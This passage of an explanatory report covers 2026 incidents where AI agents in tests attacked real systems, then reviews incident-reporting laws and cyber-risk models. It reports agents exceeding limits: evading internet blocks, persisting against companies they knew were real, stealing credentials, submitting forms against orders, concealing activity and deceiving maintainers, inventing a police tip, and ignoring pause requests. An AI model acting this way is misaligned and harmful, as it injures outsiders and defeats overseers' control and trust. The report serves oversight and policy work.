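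These were the tests, run with an outside partner called Irregular, in which the prompts wrongly described an offline simulation. Three models took part, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target. It did this in four runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four, it eventually recognised that the company was real, but carried on.
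- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Mythos stole that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. It had reasoned early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems' clocks said 2026.
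- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately, but warns that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. The UK institute's results are another reason for caution, because Mythos 5 is newer than Opus 4.7 and caused most of the trouble there.

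### The UK institute's own incident

On 28 July UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The institute had been testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. UK AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet across ten runs. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, so it had gone unnoticed for up to three days.

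The agent that tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, described earlier, also edited its past activity to look harmless when someone challenged it. It sent real people files meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The project's maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it considers several of these incidents near misses because avoiding harm depended on alert people rather than a technical barrier.

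Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in one of 35 (3%), while the other five models stayed within theirs in all 44 of their runs. These percentages aren't reliable failure rates because the runs weren't independent. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent. An agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found them and reused the accounts it had set up. Another 43 runs of Mythos 5 might produce no such actions, or many more.

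The figure of 700 agents for Hugging Face has the same problem. Most of them joined the attack after reading about other agents' success, so their decisions weren't independent. For estimating how often attacks like this begin, the incident is closer to one observation than to 700.

### Twenty visa applications

After the summer, Anthropic extended its search to tests unrelated to hacking. It found no further incidents as serious as the earlier ones, according to its October announcement, which PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes. But the US State Department confirmed that an Anthropic model had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's live website. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* dates one to May 2026 and the other 19 to August. All were incomplete, and officials processed none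 of them.

Anthropic described a test in which a model had to fill in a practice version of a government form. The practice version didn't work, so the model found the real website and submitted the form there. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats this as the explanation for the visa applications, though PJ Media notes that Anthropic did not name the agency. *Mô hình AI của Anthropic vượt giới hạn*, a Vietnamese summary of Washington Post reporting, adds that an agent submitted a federal form despite being told not to.

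In another test, on 18 July, a model invented a witness statement about an unsolved murder and sent it to the Philadelphia police, whose website flagged it as spam. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* identifies the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, which is much less capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic discovered the false tip ten weeks later. It says the model seemed to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone.

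These cases did very little harm, but unlike in the summer's incidents, nobody had asked the models to attack anything, so an instruction to hack can't explain why they acted on real systems. Anthropic hasn't published the number of such cases, so readers can't tell how common they are. It has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident that its monitoring can catch this behaviour.

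### What the test conditions allow anyone to infer

The conditions varied from one test to another.

| Test | Internet access | Instructions | Could agents finish the task as intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ExploitGym runs | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Use only the specified flaw | Often not |
| Anthropic's tests with Irregular | Open by mistake | "No internet access", but no limits on where to look | Not when the fictional target was out of reach |
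| UK AISI's simulated networks | Open on purpose | No rule against deceiving people or misusing the internet | Yes, but some prompts wrongly implied otherwise |
| Anthropic's practice form | Open | Fill in the practice form | Not when the form failed to load |

In the three sets of hacking tests, the testers had also switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. These conditions are useful for finding the most a model can do, but not for estimating how often it will misbehave, because they reward persistence, remove the safeguards that would stop the model in ordinary use and repeat the exercise thousands of times. UK AISI says the models it tested are not commercially available in that form, and that it knows of no clear sign of similar behaviour outside tests.

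After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. It found that this tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The result is OpenAI's own and covers one benchmark. Even a hundredfold reduction might not be enough for a widely used product. If an agent acted outside its limits in one test run in 100 (an invented figure), the reduction would bring the rate down to one in 10,000. If customers gave it a million similar tasks a day, that would still mean 100 cases a day.

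Impossible tasks clearly made matters worse. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can't succeed honestly has much more reason to look for a way to cheat, and more time to find one. But UK AISI observed that some agents went beyond their task even when they had the instructions they needed to solve it as intended. Checking that every task is solvable should therefore prevent many such incidents, though not all.

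The lack of stated rules explains the agents' behavior less well than it first appears to. UK AISI thought models with modern safety training didn't need to be told to leave outsiders alone, so it didn't tell them. Anthropic's prompts also set no boundaries. But OpenAI's agents had a clear rule about which method to use, and they discussed it at length while trying to get around it. The rule didn't mention third parties, but the agents' reasoning shows that they knew Hugging Face was outside the task.

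It is harder to tell whether agents knew that their actions had real effects, and UK AISI calls its evidence on this mixed. An agent that lies to a software maintainer it takes for a character in an exercise may be playing along. The effect on the maintainer is the same either way, but the distinction matters a great deal for judging how the agent would behave when it knows the stakes are real.

### What changed in threat models

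Before these events, threat models for frontier AI mostly placed the danger after a model's release, when criminals could use it, or after its theft. UK AISI now points to a "shift in the risk landscape", in which harm may also come from capable agents that exceed their permissions while being used in internal research or by trusted testers with special access. Refusing service to suspicious customers does not address this risk, because the people running the agents are the developer's own staff and partners.

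There is also no attacker whose skill or willingness a researcher could estimate, so an estimate of the risk has to consider the number of runs instead. In Anthropic's review, about one run in 23,500 led to a break-in. That rate would be easy to dismiss if the company ran only a few hundred tests, but it had run enough for this to happen six times.

Worst-case tests, which remove a model's safeguards, can now create some of the danger they are designed to reveal. Removing safeguards seemed cautious when models could do little by themselves. UK AISI says it judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved.

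The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, had already published a list of warning signs for loss of control, such as deception, manipulation and the unauthorised acquisition of resources, and a scale from Level 0 (normal operation) to Level 5 (a fundamental breakdown of control). IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places the summer's incidents at Level 2, which an incident reaches when it moves from a test environment into production and several observations point to the same warning sign. In IST's view, all three cases involved agents acquiring resources without authorisation. It considers the UK case the most worrying because that case also involved deception and manipulation.

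The mapping is useful for comparing incidents, but the rating depends on reading "production" broadly. The agents reached other organisations' production systems during tests, and their developers had not put them into ordinary use in that form. Someone who sees only "Level 2" might assume that products on sale had behaved this way. IST says that the agents were focused on completing their tasks, or appearing to, rather than on any broader goal.

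The Hugging Face attack also matters to threat models of deliberate attacks. GovAI argued that difficulty coordinating is what keeps attackers from carrying out a catastrophic attack on the power grid. In July, hundreds of agents divided up the work, appointed coordinators and shared what they stole, without any human organising them. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even if it ran for a long time.

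That weakens GovAI's constraint but doesn't remove it. The agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and METR's team couldn't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The agents attacked one company over a few days, which is much easier than a campaign against the whole grid.

### Bad tests or a new kind of risk?

Anthropic at first mostly blamed its test setup. In July it said its incidents were closer to "a harness and operational failure" (a harness is the software that connects a model to its tools) than to a failure of alignment. The best argument for this reading is that ordinary precautions were missing. IST points out that all of the summer's incidents involved disabled filters, no real-time monitoring and some route to the internet. Closing that route or watching the agents as they worked would probably have prevented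 harm to outsiders.

A month later Anthropic had changed its position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described a failure of operational security, but added two problems with the models themselves: motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence so that it can keep believing it is in a simulation, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Companies have an interest in blaming configuration, which is easier to fix than a model's character, so this change deserves more weight than the original statement.

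There is evidence that such behaviour comes partly from training. OpenAI found that training had reinforced attempts to search for hidden files and probe the limits of tools, and that these attempts increased during a training run that contributed to its internal model. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed tasks that the model could pass by cheating. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked third parties. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly. But another AI simulated all the systems the model attacked, and the models in the real incidents had not trained on such a high concentration of flawed tasks. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such behaviour, but it doesn't show how much it contributed to the incidents in July.

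The two readings conflict less than they seem to. Poor containment explains how the agents reached real systems, but not why Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real, or why OpenAI's agents joined an attack they had described as wrong. Better containment would reduce the harm either way, but it wouldn't remove the agents' tendency to attack real systems when they can reach them. Judging by 2026, people will leave connections open often enough for that to matter.

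UK AISI's caution about frequency still seems right. The incidents show that agents can do this without a malicious user or a thief, but they provide almost no basis for estimating how often agents would do it in ordinary use. They also don't show agents pursuing goals of their own, which is what many people mean by losing control of AI. Anthropic is now rerunning its models from points within the incidents, changing one feature of the environment at a time. If a model stops once the prompt states a clear boundary, the test setup was mostly at fault, but if it continues anyway, its behavior would be much harder to attribute to the tests.

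## How incident data reach governments and researchers

No American law clearly required OpenAI or Anthropic to report the incidents of summer 2026. Both companies published long accounts, but they chose what to include and when to publish. Other disclosures went worse. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI discovered one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's tests, and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

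### Sharing, reporting and response

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers and governments, usually before anything has gone wrong. Incident reporting means formally notifying an authority of an event that meets set criteria, and the law generally requires it. Incident response means containing an incident and recovering from it, and the developer's own staff do most of this work. A government can have one without the others. For example, a law requiring companies to report incidents doesn't give the receiving agency staff who can act on the reports.

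The Forum itself only does the first. In March 2025 its member companies signed a voluntary agreement to share information about frontier AI risks, and they have piloted it among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They exchange three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, which are flaws that could compromise a model, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safeguards) or poisoned training data;
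- threats, meaning the people who try to get into models or manipulate them, and their methods;
- capabilities of concern, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in biological weapons, hacking or autonomous action.

A company that receives such information through the Frontier Model Forum may use it only for nine listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or designing tests. The Forum says the first year led to concrete improvements at member firms, but its brief describes none of them, so outsiders can't judge how much the exchange achieves. The Forum says in its slides for NIST's May workshop that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting. It is still exploring how to share information with governments.

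### A near miss at a water company

An invented case helps show what each channel would catch. A developer is testing an unreleased agent on a contractor-built copy of a water company's network. The contractor forgot to remove a password that works on the real network and left a connection to the internet open. The agent finds the password and writes that it will try it on the real network next, but the test reaches its time limit first. The following morning, an engineer reads the log, closes the connection and asks the water company to change the password.

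No attack took place, so this is a near miss under the American definition. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) describes the stages that lead up to a near miss. The forgotten password is a hazard. Running an agent where it can find the password creates a "situation", and the agent's plan to use the password turns the situation into a near miss. A useful record would cover all three stages, because another developer may have hired the same contractor.

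### What the laws would catch

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. Fischer and Presta explain that this requirement arguably doesn't cover even the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no death or injury, disrupted no critical infrastructure, infringed no fundamental rights and did no serious harm to property. The European Commission has said that cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. OpenAI did report the attack, and the AI Office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The near miss at the water company involved no breach, so it is much further from the threshold.

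California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymised, aggregated summary every year from 2027. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has come true. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, even if no harm results, when it happens outside a test meant to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. This category would not cover the agent in the example, because it deceived nobody.

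New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. They shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition. Fischer and Presta say no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

CIRCIA, a 2022 federal law, would require many operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the rule implementing it was still under White House review on 11 November. Even once in effect, the rule would not require the water company to report, because the company has suffered no incident. The company could still report to CISA voluntarily, through a form that now uses the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK so that CISA can compare reports.

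A short legal deadline can reduce the time between discovering an incident and reporting it, but only better monitoring can reduce the time before discovery. Hoefer recounts that the Philadelphia police complained of a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the false tip from Anthropic's model. A 15-day deadline that runs from discovery would have started only in late September, when Anthropic found the tip. In the Australian case, the Mitiga co-founder writing in TechRadar counts 84 days from the breach to the notice, while the month in Fischer and Presta's account starts when OpenAI discovered the breach.

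### The voluntary channels in Washington

The practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 are the only American reporting channel that expressly covers cases like the one at the water company. According to The Vanguard USA, the agencies ask developers to meet any legal duties, share control incidents and near misses with CAISSI and the NSA, and give the public details, where appropriate, as early as feasible. They also recommend that developers set up a way for affected outsiders to report incidents to them. The practices are voluntary, so the developer in the example would face no penalty for not reporting.

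The White House has used stronger language. After the State Department confirmed the visa applications, President Trump's new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must disclose incidents immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility" would not be tolerated (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that ignored the demand.

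Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is responsible for the reporting system. It is meant to cover "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to the White House account quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. This is broader than the October practices because it also covers misuse and compromise. Michael was still working on the protocols with companies in November. It is unclear whether a near miss counts as one of the "other issues".

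### What outsiders can look up

The AI Incident Database is the best-known public collection of AI incidents. Members of the public submit alleged incidents, editors filter them, and anyone can search the results. Its founder began building it in late 2018 because AI developers, unlike the aviation and nuclear power industries, did not systematically collect records of their failures. Wei and Heim consider such databases a good first step but say they often lack the information needed to learn from an incident. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society rather than from the companies that know what went wrong.

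The database therefore works best for harm that outsiders can see, such as fraud with faked videos. The near miss at the water company would appear in it only if somebody made the case public.

| Channel | Who reports to whom | How fast | Who can read it | Would it record the near miss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful models to the AI Office | Without undue delay | The AI Office | No |
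| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | The office; the public gets yearly summaries from 2027 | No |
| RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers to the state | 72 hours, from 2027 | State officials | No |
| October 2026 practices | Developers to CAISSI and the NSA | Voluntary | The agencies, plus whatever the developer publishes | If the developer chooses |
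| White House task force | Developers to federal officials | "Immediately" | Federal officials | Unclear |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies to each other | Ongoing | Member companies | Possibly |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone to the editors | At any time | Everyone | Only if somebody makes it public |

The Forum's entry is "possibly" because a forgotten password is an ordinary security failure rather than a flaw in a model, but the agent's readiness to use it might count as a capability of concern. If so, five competitors could learn about the agent's behaviour, though perhaps not about the contractor's mistake.

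The developer's own log is the only place the case is certain to be recorded. A researcher who wanted to know how often agents in tests come across working passwords could not count it.

### Why companies write less down

McGregor (2026), the database's founder, thinks the whole effort is probably at an impasse. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, he writes that he had expected companies and governments to build their own collections and connect them with his, but after eight years that has mostly not happened. Companies understand their failures best, but a list of failures is also a list of harms, which anyone suing for damages has to show. A court can order a company to hand over its internal records, so an honest account of what went wrong may become the plaintiff's best evidence. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with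 about two thousand similar suits waiting on the result. Many companies instead collect user complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the word "harm".

McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without adding to the companies' liability. This could well make products safer, but it wouldn't help outside researchers, since the record stays inside the company.

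McGregor wrote in June, just before the summer's incidents, and the long reports that followed look like evidence against his account. OpenAI had little choice about reporting, because Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in. Anthropic's report is stronger evidence, because it volunteered break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed. So companies do sometimes volunteer embarrassing facts when an outsider has been harmed. McGregor's account seems more persuasive for near misses, where there is no victim to notify and nobody outside the company would find out.

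The government has tried to reduce the legal risk, though reports disagree about how. According to a Bloomberg story relayed in Arabic by the Egyptian outlet Shorouk, in November the task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed. By Geller's account, the relief would help a company in Hugging Face's position but not one in OpenAI's. By either account, an agency's promise not to take action wouldn't stop a private lawsuit.

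Other statements from Washington suggest the opposite. On 3 December the Justice Department said it would not act as a "general regulator" of AI but would prosecute misconduct (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). A month earlier, Michael had promised to publish "in the next week or two" a list of all the federal laws that apply to AI labs (The Straits Times, *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). Such a list would help a company's lawyers, who otherwise have to guess what legal consequences a candid report might have.

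Criminal liability for the break-ins themselves seems less of a worry. The main American hacking law requires proof that the attacker intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, and Fischer and Presta note that no party is clearly responsible when an AI system acts by itself.

Trade secrets are another obstacle, because a full account of an incident reveals how a developer trains and tests its models. The Frontier Model Forum had to build legal and technical arrangements that protected intellectual property and complied with competition law before its members could talk candidly. The usual compromise is to remove names and details, but that also removes much of what researchers need. For example, researchers can learn little from a yearly total of critical incidents unless they also know how many tests were run or have some description of the causes.

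### Definitions that don't add up

Each authority counts something different, so official totals could include the attack on Hugging Face twice, as a control incident and as a cybersecurity incident, or leave it out.

A bill introduced in Congress in June, H.R. 9333, tries to define the full range of terms, from "vulnerability" to "catastrophe", and to open a path to federal reporting. McGregor expects a hard political fight over the thresholds. He thinks governments should begin with security incidents, because they have collected data on software flaws for decades and few people object. But collecting data on harms increases the liability of powerful companies.

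His advice is politically sensible, but it would skew the record toward security failures. The record would include stolen weights and hijacked agents but probably omit the false police tip, because no one's security failed. NIST has noticed the gap and plans to examine what reporting and information sharing AI incidents need, according to MeriTalk.

### The agency at the receiving end

The October practices direct reports to CAISSI, which is in poor condition. An Associated Press investigation, carried in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), found in November that CAISSI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. A director hired in April lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August, Congress began asking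 why the centre had stopped publishing reports on how safely AI systems performed.

Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften findings to please the industry. Others think the centre could gain attention and money by being closer to the president. Researchers need the centre to publish, and neither outcome would necessarily help with that.

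CAISSI has not gone entirely silent, since it helped write the October practices. The AP was describing CAISSI's research on models, so how CAISSI would handle incident reports remains unknown. But a developer that reports a near miss today has little reason to expect that other developers, let alone university researchers, will learn from it.

### Mandatory and voluntary reporting

Older industries have tried most ways of reporting incidents. Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. A system can aim to help others avoid the same failure or to hold someone accountable for the harm, but few succeed at both. If a regulator fines people who send voluntary reports, people stop sending them.

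Industries can address this by running several reporting systems side by side. The Federal Aviation Administration has at least eight voluntary programmes, with separate ones for pilots, air traffic controllers, flight attendants and others. Additional sources also fill gaps in the data. One study estimated that American aviation's systems capture 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one central system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% and added details to another 7% that someone else had also reported.

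AI developers are unlikely to reach a reporting rate near 91% for near misses. A bird strike may leave a dent, and the pilot, the mechanic and the controller may each report it. But in the water company example, only the developer has a log of what the agent planned to do.

Organizations also disagree about whether mandatory systems should cover near misses. The Frontier Model Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits them better. It argues that if the law required a report of every anomaly, serious cases would be lost among trivial ones, and companies would share less with each other for fear of triggering a legal duty. Hoefer reports that GovAI recommends extending reporting regimes to near misses and finding ways to encourage early, candid reports. The Forum represents the companies that would bear the duty, so its preference is unsurprising, but its concern about volume is fair,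 particularly with agencies as small as CAISSI.

The Forum also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the cause of an incident. OpenAI's experience in Australia suggests that waiting too long to report is a danger too. The company later apologised for finishing its internal investigation before sharing anything. A short first notice, followed by the analysis, would address both concerns.

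### A regime for national security

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) makes the most demanding proposal, which would require some near misses to be reported by law. The proposal borrows from nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens, and divides the work into three phases.

1. Before releasing a frontier system, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable danger, with evidence for each claim. An incident is then any event that weakens one of the claims.
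2. The developer notifies a government agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. If necessary, the agency coordinates emergency containment.
3. The agency investigates, with extensive access to the system, and can require every relevant developer to improve its safeguards.

The definition of an incident is clever because it does not require anyone to be hurt. If the developer had claimed that its agent would never use a password it was not given, the agent's plan to try one on a real water company would weaken that claim, and the developer would have to report it. The proposal has two gaps. First, it covers only systems already released to the public, but the agent in the example was unreleased, as were some of the models in the summer's incidents. Ortega accepts that national security cases could in principle also cover internal use. Second, the developer writes the case, so it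 can avoid having to report awkward incidents by keeping its claims vague, unless the agency rejects vague cases.

The main objection to Ortega's agency follows from Wei and Heim's finding about goals. The agency would depend on developers for early and candid warnings, then use them to demand access and impose changes on the whole industry, so developers would have good reason to decide that an ambiguous event had not weakened anything. Ortega can answer that the duty to report is legal and doesn't rely on goodwill, and that a government can't wait 15 days to hear about an attack that could kill thousands. That answer is much weaker for near misses, which only the developer can see, than for disasters in progress, which are hard to hide.

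Aviation, one of the industries Ortega uses as a model, suggests a partial remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, and a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, makes the resulting rules. Splitting the proposed agency in the same way might make developers less wary of investigators. However, the United States is struggling to maintain one capable body, and a split would require staff and money for two.

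## Where operational data enter a threat model

Even with a complete record of AI incidents, researchers would need a risk model to estimate how large a risk is. They can put the data into the model at five points: when they choose scenarios, break an attack into steps, set baseline rates, estimate uplift, and later compare the model's predictions with actual losses. Published work gives real examples of the first four, but the comparison with losses still seems to be only a proposal.

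### Choosing the scenarios

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. They work at Google DeepMind, and Google's Threat Intelligence Group had recorded the attempts. They added Google's and Mandiant's records of ordinary cyber incidents and a public list of major attacks, then looked for types of attack that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI. They settled on seven:

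- phishing;
- malware, including ransomware and worms;
- flooding a service with traffic;
- secretly intercepting communications between two parties;
- slipping commands into a website's database (SQL injection);
- planting malicious code in web pages that other people open (cross-site scripting);
- exploiting flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about (zero-day attacks).

The dataset's 12,000 records may represent far fewer than 12,000 attacks. The paper's abstract describes them as AI involvement in cyber incidents, but the main text calls them attempts to use AI, such as looking up known flaws, adding encryption to malware and asking about a character-encoding problem in a file-sharing tool. One attack could involve dozens of such requests. The records also seem to come from known hacking groups that used Google's Gemini, in more than 20 countries, so they would exclude groups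 that Google hadn't identified or that preferred another company's model.

SaferAI used the seven types as a starting point for its own scenarios. According to *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the types didn't describe whole attacks, since phishing, for example, is only one step. SaferAI worked with cybersecurity experts to develop fuller scenarios, such as ransomware and the sabotage of industrial controls.

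Choosing scenarios from past incidents favours familiar crimes. Murray and colleagues concede this, and give an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with an AI worm as an example of what their selection could miss. They defend their method by arguing that new kinds of attack would probably be a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. About seven months later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any human attacker. Murray and colleagues may still be right if risk is measured in money lost, but a list of scenarios drawn from past attackers would not have included this attack.

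### Finding the expensive steps

Rodriguez and colleagues think the main danger is that AI will make the expensive parts of an attack cheap. They propose tracking the cost of carrying out a set of typical attacks as AI improves, and compare this to how a statistics office measures inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical purchases.

To find the steps that take the most resources, Murray and colleagues used Mandiant's detailed reconstructions of real attacks, which include timelines. They also asked experts to estimate the relative resources each phase required in historical cases. They counted a step as a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the attack's total resources.

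Suppose a team spends 100 hours on an attack: 50 writing an exploit, 30 scouting, 15 avoiding detection and 5 writing phishing emails. By the 10% rule, every task except the emails is a bottleneck. An AI that halves the time needed for the exploit cuts the total to 75 hours, so the team can attack a third more targets in the same time, while one that writes the emails instantly saves only 5 hours.

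SaferAI looks instead at how likely each step is to fail. If the exploit in this example takes 50 hours but nearly always works, making it faster leads to more attempts but barely raises each one's chance of success. Murray and colleagues prefer probabilities because cost combines time, money and knowledge, which are hard to convert into one another. But breach records are probably a better source for costs than for probabilities. Investigators can often work out how long each phase of a break-in took, but they will see few attacks that failed at the start, because targets rarely hire investigators for those.

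To test models on the bottlenecks they had found, Rodriguez and colleagues chose 50 existing hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs' unpublished library, so that models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Some challenges required the model to find and exploit a flaw, and others required it to avoid detection or attack a simulated network. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which could issue up to 30 commands per challenge, solved 11 of the 50. It often made simple errors in its commands, or got stuck trying small variations of the same idea.

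The model solved 40% of the challenges on avoiding detection and 30% of those on malware, but only 11% of those on gathering information and 6% of those on exploiting flaws. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI evaluations were neglecting evasion and other phases where AI shows promise. The percentages fit counts of 6 out of 15, 3 out of 10, 1 out of 9 and 1 out of 16, so a couple of lucky or unlucky runs could have changed the ranking. The ranking also went out of date quickly, as Claude Mythos was writing working exploits for browser flaws about a year later.

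A solve rate still doesn't measure how much effort an attack takes. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how much time AI saves, how reliably it does the task, how much expertise its user needs and how easily the attacker can repeat the task on other targets. Incident records could help if they included how long attackers took with AI, as Anthropic's account of the 34-hour token theft does.

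### Baseline rates from before AI

If a risk model's baseline already includes help from AI, the model will count that help twice. Suppose AI has already raised the number of attacks by 20%, and experts then apply the 50% increase they expect from it to that higher number. The model will estimate 80% more attacks than there would be without AI, instead of 50%.

SaferAI's team therefore relied mostly on figures covering the previous two or three years, before attackers had widely adopted AI. It took them from security media, government agencies, the police, and companies that sell security products or advice. To support its choice of period, the team points out that even in February 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved only 5% of BountyBench tasks. But it defines its baseline as a world in which AI can't solve even the easiest test task the team considered. GPT-4o was already solving some Cybench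 tasks in May 2024, so the more recent figures may not fit that definition.

The team also warns that figures more than a year old may not describe current crime. Researchers who want figures from before AI have to use old ones, which become more outdated every year.

Other difficulties affect all the team's sources. Attackers publish very little, and mostly about their successes. Victims may keep quiet to protect their reputations, and can report only the attacks they notice. Sources rarely give a success rate for a particular step, let alone for a particular kind of attacker and victim. Published figures often rest on unstated assumptions, so values for the same statistic vary widely between sources.

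This could happen with security vendors. A firm whose software blocks malicious traffic might count every automated probe as an attack, which would make attacks look very common and almost always unsuccessful. A firm that investigates break-ins mostly sees attackers who got in, so to it attacks will look rarer and much more successful. Averaging the two success rates wouldn't help, because the firms aren't counting the same thing. Both firms also know only about their own customers, who may be better protected than other companies.

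Police figures tend to be too low. The FBI's complaint centre recorded $16.6 billion in losses from 859,532 complaints in 2024. Anterola and colleagues treat that as a lower limit and start from an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, about 30 times as much. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti produced that estimate by combining surveys of British businesses and individual Americans with data on worldwide security spending, so it includes spending on protection as well as losses.

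The choice of baseline can change a result enormously. SaferAI's model of ransomware against smaller firms and Anterola and colleagues' nearest equivalent start from these figures:

| Ransomware against smaller firms, without AI | SaferAI | Anterola and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | 500,000 |
| Chance of success | 6.4% | 20% |
| Damage per success | About $0.8 million | $550,000 |
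| **Yearly harm** | **$102 million** | **$55 billion** |

The totals differ more than 500-fold, mainly because the number of attempts differs. Much of the gap probably comes from scope, since SaferAI modelled only one kind of gang using one method of entry. But there is no public count of ransomware attempts to show how much of the gap is due to scope and how much to error. SaferAI had an expert review each of its baseline models, but acknowledges that seeing the finished figures may have influenced the reviewers' own estimates.

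### From incident data to a threshold

Murray and colleagues decided that reports of AI-related incidents were too scarce to use for estimating uplift, and might not be informative about newer models. Anterola and colleagues use incident data less directly. They divide the $500 billion among ten "pathways", each of which combines a level of attacker with a type of crime, and then estimate what AI adds to each:

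added yearly harm = baseline attempts × extra attempts due to AI (as a share of the baseline) × chance that an extra attempt succeeds × damage per success

They do this for an AI as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, assuming that the public can use it. Four of the ten pathways look like this:

| Pathway | Baseline attempts | Extra attempts | Chance of success | Damage per success | Added harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
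| Phishing for passwords | 80 million | 20% | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Ransomware against smaller firms | 500,000 | 10% | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 50,000 | 10% | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | 60 | 2% | 0.2% | $3 billion | $7 million |

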